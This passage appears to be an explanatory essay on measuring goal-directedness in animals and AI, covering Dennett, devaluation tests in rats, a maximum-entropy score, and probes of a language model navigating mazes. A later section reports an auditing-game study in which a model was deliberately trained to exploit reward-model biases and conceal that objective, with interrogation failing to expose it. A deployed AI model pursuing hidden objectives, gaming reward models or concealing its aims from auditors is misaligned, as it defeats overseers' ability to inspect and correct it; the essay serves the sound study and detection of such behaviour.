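A realist need not side with Dennett about the thermostat, even though its setting is an internal state that causes its behaviour, because the thermostat fails Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. If somebody rewired the system so that closing the switch cooled the room, the thermostat would still close the switch as the room got colder, because it has no representation of what the switch does.

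During training, the assumption that a rat wants pellets predicts the behaviour of a habit-driven rat and a planning rat equally well. Once the pellets have become repellent, the same assumption predicts that both rats will stop pressing the lever, but only the planning rat does. A realist concludes that the habit-driven rat was never pressing for pellets. If we judged only by predictions made during training, we would have to say that both rats had the goal.

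Dennett's view doesn't have to be this crude. If the goal must predict behaviour in unusual situations as well as familiar ones, the habit-driven rat lacks the goal on either view. The remaining disagreement is about why the devaluation test matters. For a realist, passing it is evidence of something inside the rat, while on the predictive view it is part of what having the goal amounts to. The two views would differ on whether an agent had the goal if it matched the planner in every possible situation by looking up its responses in a table. No real brain could hold a table that large, so for actual animals the difference may be small.

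### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function. The next step is to describe how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence, while assuming as little else about them as possible. For a single choice, these agents are Boltzmann-rational, as in inverse reinforcement learning: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 they choose at random. The score uses whichever β predicts the real agent best:

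score = average of [log P(action) − log(1 / number of options)]

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is the natural logarithm of 2, because the formula then gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for going to the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is:

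0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

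The score depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to measure. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring results rather than actions. An agent can also score low because it is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

The measure also can't distinguish the two rats during training if they press equally often, because both get the same score. Nor would it distinguish them in the extinction test, at least if we calculated it for the world as it really is. An agent scores 0 for anything it can't affect, and pressing doesn't affect the food in that test, so even the planning rat would score 0 for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that comparing an agent's behaviour across changed conditions might distinguish true goals from those that merely fit one setting, but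 they leave this to later work.

### How exact is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective, partly because goals are underspecified. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, and it might want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. Cream cheese might satisfy it, or legal ownership of the cheese. Each added detail defines a slightly different goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit a great many of them.

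Rajcic and Søgaard also point to cases that the mathematics handles badly. A mouse searching for cheese in a maze that has none gets the same score as a mouse wandering about. And if two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Models that can represent these expectations soon become too large to solve. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

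Experiments can settle some details of an animal's goal. The rats that had their fill of one flavour of carbohydrate solution still preferred to work for the other, so they wanted something more specific than carbohydrate. Other details would never make a difference to what the animal does. Dennett and Bennett agree that in such cases there is no hidden fact about which goal the animal has. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans, wanting no exact number of them, and is baffled when the waiter asks how many.

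A goal can therefore be real and still be vague. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using these measures as rough tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their objections are stronger against a single scale for all agents. Comparing a mouse's score of 0.19 for cheese with a language model's score means little when the tasks, the available options and the descriptions of the goal all differ.

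### Reading a language model's map

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goal when its behaviour leaves the goal uncertain, because different systems could pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, most researchers work on an easier problem, since they usually study the activity of a single network while it responds to inputs they know.

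Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small, freely available OpenAI model. They gave it a complete text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model attempted each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty to full of walls.

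In the smallest mazes, 97% of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

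They then recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its move. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was in each square of the maze from this activity. The probe identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average.

The researchers used this decoded map to check whether a wrong move made sense given what the model seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Still, under a purely behavioural score, every such move counts as evidence against the model having the goal, even if the model was heading for where it thought the goal was.

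Arghal and colleagues used a second probe to read the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, this probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Predicting several moves in a row was harder. From the activity before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map became harder to read after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze to the choice of the next step.

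None of this shows that the model used the map the probe had found. To test that, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, such as the description of the maze. Altering single layers at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The evidence for planning in the Sokoban network was stronger in this respect, because altering its internal plans changed its behaviour.

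### Searching for a hidden objective

Arghal and colleagues knew what their model was supposed to do because they had told it. A goal is harder to find when nobody has stated it, especially if the model conceals it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic organised an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a model that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. The model exploited the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and hid this. Methods from the game later influenced audits of models intended for real use.

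In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise on it. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to favour answers that exploited the biases, but left five out of this stage. The model also came to exploit those five more often, so it had learned more than a list of separately rewarded tricks. Finally, they trained it to keep its objective secret.

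After that, questioning almost never worked, even when an automated interrogator knew the secret or could write the opening words of the model's reply. The researchers also tried having the model write the user's side of a conversation, or complete a passage about an assistant that behaved strangely. These methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but they essentially failed on the rebuilt one.

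Examining the model's internal activity was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. One feature became active when the model recommended films for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents about reward models. These habits look unrelated from the outside, but the shared feature suggests that the model had connected them.

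However, Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they examined the feature, and they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't. In the original Llama model, the feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects as well as machine learning, so its meaning would not have been obvious.

Another of their tests raises doubts about whether the rebuilt Llama model has the objective of pleasing reward models. They showed it a news article that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. Like the experiments that gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs, this checks whether behaviour follows new information about what earns approval. The model was only slightly more likely to adopt a preference when the article attributed it to reward models, and the difference could have been chance. In the earlier model, a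 version of Anthropic's Haiku, that difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model certainly exploits biases it has read about in training, but there is much less evidence that it will find new ways to please a reward model.

### Represented outcomes and effective ones

A probe can reveal that an agent has information about an outcome, but the agent might be seeking that outcome, avoiding it or merely predicting it. A rat that presses from habit may still expect a pellet. Its brain activity might represent the pellet before every press, along with the fact that pellets are now disgusting, without either influencing the pressing. Similarly, the language model would have had to represent the goal square even if its instructions had been to stay away from it.

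Changing the representation is more informative. If researchers could move the goal on the model's internal map and the model then headed for the new place, they would know that the map guided its moves. To find out whether it went there because it valued the goal, they would also have to run a devaluation test inside the network, changing the value the model assigned to the goal and checking whether it still went there.

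Failing to find a representation doesn't rule out a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked the animal's progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A probe trained to find the goal's location might miss this activity.

Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour is ambiguous, as when an agent fails because of a false belief or hides what it is doing. But it can't replace behavioural evidence. Dennett held that an internal feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating what the agent does. Realists needn't accept that as a definition, but they still can't tell whether a feature represents a goal until they know how it affects behaviour.
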